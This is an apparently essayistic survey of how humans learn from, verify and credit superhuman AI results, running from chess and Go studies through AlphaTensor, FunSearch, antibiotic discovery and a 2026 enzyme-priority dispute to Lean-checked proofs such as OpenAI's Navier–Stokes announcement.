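| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported improvement of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.) In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 new ones afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

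Scores rose by an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With eight rises, two falls and this average, the ordinary standard error across the thirteen concepts must be at least about 0.32. The average rise would still be more than twice that, so luck is not the most likely explanation. But if studying the lines had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still improve one time in sixteen.

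A larger problem is that the researchers describe no control group. They acknowledge that players may have been primed to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. A grandmaster who has seen twelve puzzles in which the obvious attacking move was wrong has reason to distrust the obvious move in the thirteenth, whatever concept it involves. The researchers answer that top players routinely look for such moves anyway. But these players had missed three-quarters of the solutions in the first phase, so a hint about what kind of move to expect could have raised their scores substantially.

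When the researchers taught networks, they dealt with this problem by training some of them on random positions. They could run a similar comparison with people. Half the players would study prototypes of the concept they would be tested on, and the other half would study equally surprising AlphaZero moves that illustrate other concepts. If both groups improved equally, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero's style, which might well be useful, but not the particular concept. Such a trial would need many more than four players, and few people are as strong as these four.

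Kramnik had also helped to study AlphaZero's network for the earlier paper on probes. He already had this background when he took the first test, so it would not invalidate his improvement, but it makes him a poor guide to how other players would do.

The players' comments suggest that they understood at least some of what they saw. One called an idea "very nice" but "hard to spot". On the concept that includes the bishop move to g5, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The trial is good evidence that grandmasters can follow AlphaZero's solutions once they see them, but much weaker evidence that they learned the concepts the researchers used to select the puzzles.

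### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data, although nobody controlled what the players studied. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after both. The Decision Quality Index is

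100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance after the human's move)

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo's move would win 54% of the time and the human's 51%, the index is 97. The researchers compared years while allowing for differences between players, so that a few stars couldn't account for a change by themselves. Decision quality had hardly improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and then it rose sharply.

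KataGo evaluates ordinary positions reasonably well, despite its trouble with rings of stones. But the index measures how good moves are by KataGo's evaluation. The index can't show players winning more often, because their opponents were learning too.

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before, and subtracted its move number from 60. A game that leaves known sequences at move 10 therefore scores 50. Scores jumped after AlphaGo because players were leaving known sequences earlier, although one would expect scores to fall as the database fills up.

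The researchers say they have not established whether novelty made the decisions better, although the paper's title suggests that it did. The figures are less clear than the title. Before the new programs, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11. Novel moves therefore improved more, but they were still about 0.09 points worse than the rest. Each game also has only one novel move by this definition, which would account for about 3% of the total improvement in a sequence of 60 moves. This understates the role of new ideas, because every move after the novel one is also played in an unfamiliar position.

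If everyone abandons the old openings for the same few new ones, each game may look novel at first while the openings become more alike. Something like this seems to have happened after the AI programs appeared, when the patterns formed by the first eight moves became less diverse across nearly 70,000 professional games.

### Seeing the moves or seeing the analysis

For about a year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, most professionals could study the games DeepMind published but could not query the program. That changed in October 2017 with Leela Zero, a free program that anyone could run. It showed candidate moves, its estimated chance of winning after each one, and the continuation it predicted.

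Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this sequence of events to find out which kind of information helped. They analyzed 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, using Leela Zero to calculate the Human-AI Gap, which is how much worse each move was than the program's own choice. The gap averaged 3.52 percentage points. It barely narrowed after AlphaGo's match but narrowed markedly after Leela Zero came out, so the researchers concluded that people learned from the program's reasoning rather than from its moves alone. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports the same finding for 1.3 million professional moves and uses the same kind of measure to detect a player who cheated with a program's help.

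South Korea's compulsory military service allowed a comparison, because some male players had no access to the programs during their 18 to 24 months of service. Players with access improved significantly after Leela Zero's release, but those without access did not. This makes it less likely that Korean professionals were improving for some unrelated reason. But soldiers also have less time to train and fewer strong players to practise with, so the comparison can't completely isolate the programs' effect.

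The word "reasoning" also overstates what Leela Zero displays. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, quoted in Park, say that how much a human can infer from a program's best line "depends on the player". The display contains neither the concepts that Schut and colleagues looked for nor an explanation of the process that leads the network to rate one position above another. It is closer to what Roycroft had, except that it gives estimates instead of certainties.

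Leela Zero gave players a new kind of information, but it also let them analyse any position, including those from their own games, as often as they liked. A professional might ignore the expected lines, look only for the moves at which her estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, and practise avoiding such mistakes. She might also pick up the program's habits from thousands of its games without reasoning about them. We can't tell from the period before October 2017 whether players learned from the expected lines or in these other ways, because AlphaGo's published games gave them so much less to study.

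The date is uncertain too. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) studied 749,190 professional moves and also found a clear improvement, especially early in the game, with players choosing the program's preferred moves more often. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the study found that move quality began to rise after a free program with a learned network came out in early 2017. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. If professionals were already using such a program in early 2017, they had analysis as well as AlphaGo's moves for part of the period in which Shin and colleagues assume they had only the moves.

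A trial could separate these explanations by giving every player unlimited access to a program but showing each group a different amount of its analysis. One group would see only the best move in any position they asked about, a second would also see the estimated chances of winning, and a third would see both of these and the moves the program expected to follow. All the players would later play without help in positions they had not studied.

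### Memorised openings

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, written by a Go player, argues that professionals may have improved simply by memorising the openings the programs play most often. Much of the early game between strong players consists of *joseki*, or memorised standard sequences. The writer says he typically makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and these matter less than later ones. In his view, players raised their scores in the part of the game that can be memorised but not in the part where they have to think.

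Shin and colleagues had tested this explanation in several ways:

- About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice. The quality of these moves rose as well, although nobody could have got them by memorising KataGo's best move.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the database. Quality still rose between moves 21 and 50.
- Players also made better replies just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred sequence.
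- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, dated just before the programs became available. Human play still became more novel afterwards, so players weren't only repeating sequences from those games.

The critic finds none of this convincing, and the structure of Go supports him on some points. Because a board has four corners, two players can reach a whole-board position nobody has seen before and still play a memorised sequence in the next corner. A memorised move may also differ from KataGo's first choice, because it came from another program or because KataGo rates two moves almost equally. Joseki also include prepared answers to common mistakes, so a player can reply well from memory when an opponent departs from the usual sequence.

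But his claim that nothing improved after move 60 goes further than the evidence. The 2023 study didn't examine later moves. In the 2021 study, the gap narrowed in each player's first 50 moves, roughly the first 100 moves of a game, but not in the next 90 moves per player. Players do use some corner sequences that late, but by then much of the board contains fights that no one could have prepared for.

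Memorising and understanding also overlap. A player who has learned a sequence still has to decide which corner to play it in and whether it suits the surrounding stones, and a bad choice would lower her score on the index. Learning when a sequence works is at least part of learning a transferable principle. Researchers can't tell from the records how much of this professionals learned, because nobody knows what each of them had studied. A researcher could find out by asking players which of the program's sequences they know, then giving them positions in which a small change makes the usual continuation bad. Players who had only memorised the sequence would still play the usual continuation.

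The machines remain far ahead of the professionals, whatever the professionals have learned. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) notes that no human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken literally, these ratings mean that a top professional would win about one game in 1,600.

### Chess players and AlphaZero

If people learn readily from networks trained by self-play, chess should show it too. In a 2022 working paper, "AlphaZero Ideas", the economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta investigated whether leading players had adopted AlphaZero's ideas. Schut and colleagues treat this as a question researchers have only begun to study. Advancing the rook's pawn up the board is an obvious idea to track, but a grandmaster who does it today may have learned it from AlphaZero's games, Sadler and Regan's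 book, Leela Chess Zero or other players. Counting these pawn moves would show how far the idea had spread, but not how players learned it or whether they know when it works.

*Computers and chess masters* measures the quality of play instead, using millions of moves by elite players. The best players improved fairly steadily over four decades, without a sudden jump like the one in Go. The arrival of programs with trained neural networks had no clear effect on them.

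The difference between the games may be due more to players' earlier access to strong programs than to how well networks teach. By the time AlphaZero appeared, chess players had spent about twenty years with programs that could beat them and show them the best lines. Before 2016, top Go players had never had a program stronger than themselves. Part of their improvement since then may be what any strong program would have given them, even one built on hand-written rules. That part would show that experts can learn from superhuman answers, but not that they had absorbed ideas peculiar to learned networks.

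People can also lose what they learn from a machine. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, point out that human Go moves have matched those of programs like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggest that players copied the programs' solutions and kept them. They tested the idea with chains of participants, each of whom could learn from the one before. When an algorithm took one place in a chain, the people just after it did better, but the gain soon disappeared as later participants returned to solutions that came more naturally to them. Go professionals can avoid this problem by consulting the program again before every tournament.

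## Machine discoveries in science and engineering

A Go professional who doubts a program's advice can try the program on another position, but a scientist who gets a strange answer from a machine has to test it some other way. That test might take a second on a computer or ten years in a laboratory. New methods for matrix multiplication are among the easier results to test, since anyone with patience and school algebra can check them.

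### What it means to save a multiplication

To multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, a student works out four entries, each the sum of two products. The top-right entry, for example, is *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. That makes eight multiplications in all. In 1969, the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

*p* = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) and *q* = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂

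If you add *p* and *q*, the two copies of *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ cancel and leave the top-right entry. So far this saves nothing, but Strassen uses *p* again for the bottom-right entry and *q* again for the top-left one.

Strassen's method replaces one multiplication with extra additions. This saves work for large matrices, because one can cut a matrix into four blocks and treat each block as a single entry. Multiplying two blocks takes much more work than adding them, and the method can be used again inside each block. For *N* × *N* matrices, the work then grows in proportion to *N*^2.807 instead of *N*³. The method must never swap the order of a product, because *AB* and *BA* are generally different when *A* and *B* are blocks. Applied twice, it multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

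### AlphaTensor and the mathematicians who improved on it

In 2022, DeepMind turned the search for such methods into a single-player game and adapted AlphaZero to play it. The program, AlphaTensor, starts with a three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones (a tensor) that records which products belong in which entries of the answer. For 4 × 4 matrices, the grid has 16 × 16 × 16 cells. In each move, the program chooses one product like *p* or *q* and the entries that will use it, then subtracts the product's contribution from the grid. The game ends when only zeros remain, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications the method uses.

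AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic, it found a method for 5 × 5 matrices that uses 96 multiplications, two fewer than the previous record. It also improved on the best known methods for some matrix sizes in ordinary arithmetic.

Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two mathematicians in Linz, had got the 5 × 5 case down to 95. They started from AlphaTensor's own method and rewrote it until one multiplication became unnecessary. Two months later they published a simple search built on a step called a flip. Write *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c* for "multiply *a* by *b* and add the result to the entries listed in *c*". If two products share a factor, then

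*a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c* + *a* ⊗ *b*′ ⊗ *c*′ = *a* ⊗ (*b* + *b*′) ⊗ *c* + *a* ⊗ *b*′ ⊗ (*c*′ − *c*)

A flip doesn't change the answer, so the search can make flips at random, and occasionally two products become similar enough to merge into one. In 2025, Moosbauer and Michael Poole combined flips with symmetry and reached 93 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices, this time in ordinary arithmetic as well.

AlphaTensor's result was new and valuable, but people soon surpassed part of it with flip search, a method that uses no learned network and fits in one line of algebra. They did this without knowing what had happened inside AlphaTensor's network, because they could analyze the method itself.

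### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system in which language models rewrite code, worked less directly. It improved a program, supplied by DeepMind, that searches numerically for multiplication methods. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives examples of the kind of change involved, such as replacing gradient descent, the usual step-by-step way of reducing an error, with a technique that converges faster. In May 2025, DeepMind announced that one of the improved programs had found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. People can read the search program, but the method it found is still a list of 48 products.

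Abraham Waksman had already published a method with only 46 multiplications in 1970, but it swaps the order of some products and so doesn't work on blocks. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* credits AlphaEvolve with a method for real numbers too, but AlphaEvolve's method used the imaginary unit *i* even for matrices without complex entries. In June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* gave a version without *i*.

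An appendix to that paper shows the trick for another of AlphaEvolve's methods, which multiplies a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 one with 63 multiplications. The mathematicians looked for symmetries of the method and used them to guide a search for a change of coordinates that multiplies certain rows and columns by *i*. The factors of *i* cancel in the final answer, so the new method solves the same problem using only ordinary fractions as coefficients. This is a modest explanation of the solution. It shows that the complex numbers came from how AlphaEvolve wrote the method down and were not needed for it to work.

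*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version of the method with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, which works in any number system where one can divide by 2. Applied recursively to smaller and smaller blocks, it multiplies two *N* × *N* matrices in about 7⅜ × *N*^2.792 operations. A well-known variant of Strassen's method, due to Shmuel Winograd, takes about 6 × *N*^2.807. The new method's smaller exponent outweighs its larger constant only when the matrices have around a million rows or more. Other ways of representing the matrices lower the constant to 5⅔, but similar tricks also help Strassen's method. The paper reports no measured gain in speed and leaves such experiments for later. By September 2026, 16 months after the announcement, mathematicians had simplified the method and made it more general, but its practical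 value was still uncertain.

### A program that people could read

FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, returns a program instead of an object. Its best-known result, from December 2023, concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line (lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter at the other). The card game Set is the case *n* = 4. It has 81 cards, and the largest collection without a winning triple has 20.

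For *n* = 8 there are 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set contained 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512. To find it, a language model wrote many versions of a short function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority, adding each one to the set unless it completed a line. FunSearch kept the functions that produced large sets and had the model write variations on them.

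Readable code helped the researchers with a related problem about "admissible sets", which mathematicians use to build cap sets in very high dimensions. They read one program, written for 12 coordinates, and noticed that it treated the coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within a group did not change the result, a symmetry nobody had asked for. The researchers then searched only for solutions with this symmetry, which left far fewer possibilities, and found larger sets than before. This raised the guaranteed growth rate of cap sets from about 2.2180ⁿ to 2.2202ⁿ. The best known upper limit is still much higher, at about 2.756ⁿ, but the symmetry is a transferable principle, since it helped the researchers solve cases that the original program had not.

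They also found the explanation quickly, since it appeared in the same paper as the discovery. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, said that studying the programs taught him something a list of numbers would not have.

But people can also find symmetries in objects, as mathematicians did when they removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's methods. And a short program doesn't always help people understand its results, as chess tablebases show. Readable code gives people a place to start, but FunSearch's users were lucky to find something simple in it.

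### Chips that work and detectors that nobody has built

Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, works on chips for very high radio frequencies, where the shape of the metal on the chip determines how signals move. Engineers normally pick a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. In December 2024, Sengupta's group described a method that instead divides the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 20 × 20 grid allows about 10^120 layouts, far too many to simulate. The group therefore trained a network on simulated examples to predict how a layout will affect a signal, and used the predictions to search for one with the properties they wanted. The search takes minutes, whereas an engineer might need weeks.

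The layouts look like random blotches. The group had circuits manufactured, including amplifiers that work over an unusually wide range of frequencies, and measured them. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said when Princeton announced the results. He also said the method sometimes produces faulty designs, which people have to correct.

Engineers lack a short explanation of the solution here. They know the equations that govern the chip and can simulate the currents in every square of metal, but they can't say what each blotch is for. They are still better off than Adrian Thompson was with his evolved circuit, whose behaviour didn't appear in simulation at all. The missing explanation becomes a problem if a customer wants the same amplifier for a slightly different frequency. An engineer who understood the layout could adjust it, but Sengupta's group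 would probably have to run the search again.

Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program called Urania to design gravitational-wave detectors. Detectors such as LIGO split a laser beam, send the two halves down arms several kilometres long, and recombine them to detect tiny changes in the arms' lengths. Urania starts with a large simulated network of mirrors and lasers and adjusts their properties to make the detector more sensitive. In 2025, the physicists published 50 of the resulting designs. They calculated that the best could increase the volume of space that astronomers can observe by up to 50 times.

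Urania uses ordinary numerical optimisation, so people can follow the program, but at first they couldn't understand the designs it produced. Adhikari told *Quanta* magazine that the early ones looked like "alien things", and that he would have called them ridiculous if a student had brought them to him. After months of work, his team understood a design that sends the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before it reaches the sensor. It seemed to rely on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. The team has explained some of the other designs, but many remain puzzling, and it published the collection partly so that others could study it.

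Nobody has built any of the 50 designs as a full-scale detector, so physicists know their performance only from simulation. As Robert Feldt found with his aircraft brakes, a search can exploit a mistake in a simulator as easily as a law of physics. An explanation is therefore more valuable for the ring than it would be for a chip. The Russian theory didn't depend on Urania's simulator, so it gives physicists a separate reason to think the ring would work.

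### Antibiotics with a reason attached

In 2020, researchers at MIT trained a network on about 2,300 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They used the network to search a library of existing drugs and drug candidates, and it picked out a compound that chemists had investigated as a diabetes treatment. The researchers named the compound halicin and found that it killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cured infections in mice. The network gave only a score, so the team had to do experiments to learn that halicin disrupts the flow of charged particles across the bacterium's membrane.

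Three years later, Felix Wong and others from the same laboratory designed a search that would also help explain its results. They tested about 39,000 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained neural networks on the results, and used them to score some 12 million more. For each promising molecule, a program then looked for the smallest piece that would still get a high score on its own. It used Monte Carlo tree search, the technique AlphaGo used to choose moves, with each move removing part of the molecule. The researchers grouped candidates that shared a piece, tested 283 compounds, and found a new structural class of antibiotics. One compound in the class worked against resistant infections in mice.

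This is a limited process explanation. It identifies the part of the molecule that led to the high score, but not how the network used that part or how the drug kills bacteria. It was still useful, because a chemist who knows which part matters can look for safer or stronger related molecules, whereas a score alone would give her one molecule at a time.

Laboratories are also getting faster at explaining how such drugs work. In 2025, Jon Stokes's group at McMaster University used a second network to predict which bacterial protein their new compound, enterololin, attaches to. Experiments supported the prediction within months, although this kind of work can take years. None of these compounds is an approved medicine yet.

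### Duede's argument

Scientists found halicin using a network that nobody can interpret, but this hasn't made anyone trust the experiments less. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues more generally that scientists often don't need to justify an opaque network's output, which many philosophers had worried they couldn't do. Philosophers of science have long separated the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. If scientists only get an idea from a network and then establish it by other means, the network's opacity does no harm.

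His clearest example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians describe a knot with various numbers, some from geometry and some from algebra, and suspected that the two kinds were connected. In 2021, a group that included DeepMind researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic number, the signature σ, from a knot's geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% by chance, so there was probably something to find. The researchers then measured which inputs affected its predictions most, and three stood out. They combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed a formula. They constructed knots that broke the formula, corrected it, and proved that for some constant *c*, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

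|2σ − slope| ≤ *c* · vol · inj⁻³

Here vol is the knot's volume and inj is its injectivity radius, another geometric measure. The network does not appear in the proof, so the proof's validity does not depend on where the idea came from.

Finding the three important inputs could be seen as a way of interpreting the network. Duede answers that the researchers could have tried different combinations of inputs instead, and that the proof doesn't depend on this step. He is right about the proof, but the step saved the researchers work, so even a little process explanation can help in the context of discovery.

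Duede's other example is a 2018 study that trained a network to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur. The network had a 0.85 chance of ranking a place with an aftershock above a place without one, compared with 0.583 for the standard theory and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers compared the network's maps with known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all of its predictions. Duede concludes that an opaque network led to better theory. The following year, however, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo got the same score with a simple statistical model with two adjustable parameters. Their result doesn't weaken the physical findings, which supports Duede. But the network's opacity had hidden how simple the pattern was, and someone who saw only the score could easily have credited the network with a much deeper discovery.

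### When no test is cheap

The argument depends on there being another way to test the idea, and some ideas are much harder to test than others.

| What the machine suggests | Independent test | What people rely on until then |
|---|---|---|
| A way to multiply matrices | Expand the products, in seconds | Nothing else needed |
| An antibiotic | Bacteria in a dish, then animals, then years of trials in people | Earlier stages of testing |
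| A radio chip | Manufacture and measure it | Simulation |
| A gravitational-wave detector | Build an instrument several kilometres long | Simulation and, for some designs, theory |
| A patient's risk of cancer | Wait years for a diagnosis | The network's past accuracy |

Duede accepts that opacity matters in the last case, because a doctor who acts on the prediction is treating it as a finding. As a scientific example, he mentions protein folding, where biologists use a network's predicted structures directly. In a footnote he adds that scientists "routinely underestimate" the problem.

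The detector is a harder case for Duede's account. Its design is only a suggestion until somebody builds it, so by his account the opacity should be harmless. But a funding agency would have to choose one of the 50 designs and spend perhaps a billion dollars before the decisive test. Duede thinks that a network's past success is reason enough to pursue its ideas. That seems right for Wong's team, who could test 283 compounds and expect most of them to fail. An agency that can afford only one attempt needs better grounds, and a solution explanation is one of the few things that could provide them. So whether opacity is harmless depends on how much it costs to pursue a bad idea, as well as on whether people treat the output as an idea or a finding.

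Another limitation of independent tests, even inexpensive ones, is that they can catch a network's bad suggestions but can't reveal good candidates that it missed. Wong's team tested a few hundred of the 12 million compounds that the networks had scored. If the networks fail to recognize some kind of antibiotic, it will be among the millions that nobody tested.

### Who had the idea?

Duede's argument is about whether a result is true, but the system's opacity causes serious problems in a dispute that began in September 2026 over who a result belongs to.

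On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* that its language model had made a discovery in biology with only "high-level direction" from people. The company's scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 copies of the model worked for 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One copy found a stretch of repeated DNA beside the gene for such an enzyme in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

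Anthropic's scientists found that a 2022 experiment had recorded many small RNA molecules from the repeats during an infection. When the scientists put the repeats into *E. coli*, the bacteria made the RNA too. But they haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses this RNA, as Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports. Nobody knows what the system does. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper had already described the enzyme and the non-coding region next to it. The claimed discovery is that this region contains repeats, and that the repeats, the enzyme and a neighbouring gene belong together.

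Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group already knew this. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group had linked them to the repeats more than a year before the announcement. They called them "jumbotrons" and had not yet published, but they had used Claude for years and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. They had also analysed the same 2022 experiment. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years.

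Mestre says that Anthropic's system might have used his work, but he doesn't claim to know that it did. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on any users' conversations, and that its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that no established evidence contradicts this. The system could have drawn on a patent instead of private conversations. A company that Mestre had advised filed one covering the enzymes in 2023, and patent applications normally become public after 18 months, though this one may not mention the repeats. Or the system may have found the repeats independently. Mestre says that "everyone in the field is doing more or less the same things".

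Anthropic has partly explained how Claude made the discovery. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session records show Claude reading the raw DNA and spotting the repeats, which they trace to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence of how Claude recognised the pattern once it was looking at the right sequence, but weaker evidence of why it looked there and took the pattern seriously. Something learned from Mestre's work would have helped with those steps. Mestre doubts that the system could have found such rare enzymes so quickly without help, because their RNA genes are hard to tell from random DNA.

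If the system worked independently, the idea was still new only to the system, or P-creative in Boden's terms, because Mestre's group had it first. If it drew on his drafts, the idea was hardly new even to the system. The finding would be equally true either way, so experiments on the viruses cannot show whether the system used the drafts. Anthropic could partly test this by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre told Claude about the repeats. If the older model found them too, his drafts could not have been the source. If it missed them, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be worse at biology. In 2026, a mathematician who had used OpenAI's models on a problem raised a similar worry after the company claimed to have a proof.

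## Machine proofs that are verified but not understood

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed that the smallest such map must contain one of more than a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer worked for over a thousand hours to confirm that the smallest map can't contain any of them. For each arrangement, one could colour a smaller map with four colours and extend the result to the whole map. Nobody could read all of the computer's work, and some mathematicians wouldn't accept it as a proof.

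William Thurston, a leading geometer, thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that a theorem is true, and the computer had supplied only verification. He judged mathematical work by whether it helps people think more clearly, not by how many theorems it produces.

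In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson used a computer to prove the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees studied the proof for four years and would say only that they were 99% sure of it. Hales then organised a project, which ran from 2003 to 2014, to have a computer check every logical step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that its 500,000 lines took about 20 years of human work.

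People could learn from those years of work. In 2020, Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked volunteers to check by computer a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he wasn't certain of the argument. Halfway through, he reported learning from the work that the argument succeeded because it turned a hard problem about real numbers into an easier one about whole numbers. The volunteers had to understand each step well enough to translate it for the computer. In 2026, AI systems became able to do the translation, and Anthropic's wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

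### What a check in Lean guarantees

Most of these newer proofs are in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so Lean checks a proof much as an ordinary program checks that something entered as a date is a date. A large part of the software translates what the author wrote, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A small part, the kernel, then checks the translation step by step. If the kernel accepts it, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, whether or not anyone can read the proof.

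The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has described what else people need to know before they rely on such a check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, proposes a series of tests:

1. Does the Lean statement say what the mathematicians meant?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but people have to answer the first. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions for *n* ≥ 3. But the Lean version allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would never accept a proof of it, so that mistake is fairly harmless. Accidentally adding the condition that *c* is smaller than *a* would be worse, because the statement would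 then be true and easy to prove, and the kernel would rightly accept a proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

Statements can also be very long. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions in the version that the company Axiom formalised in 2026. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

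Lean itself has had bugs, including one in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, so people check important proofs with several kernels. Programmers have written these kernels in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

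∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity and *f* any outside force. Viscosity evens out differences in speed, but the term (*u* · ∇)*u*, by which the fluid carries its own motion along, can concentrate them. Whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can do this, at least when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

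OpenAI had assigned groups of agents, which were copies of an unreleased model, to try different approaches, then collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to others. The agents found the proof after about 88 hours, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens, the pieces of text in which language models write. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 700 years to read them all, so even a complete record of the agents' work would be no use as a process explanation. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing would have cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

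The formal proof took another 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares this with a 2005 estimate that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, in which case a person would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper.

Mathematicians generally accepted the result but learned little from the paper. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to "extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his research, complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how the ideas fit together. He thought the paper might help the field if it were seriously rewritten.

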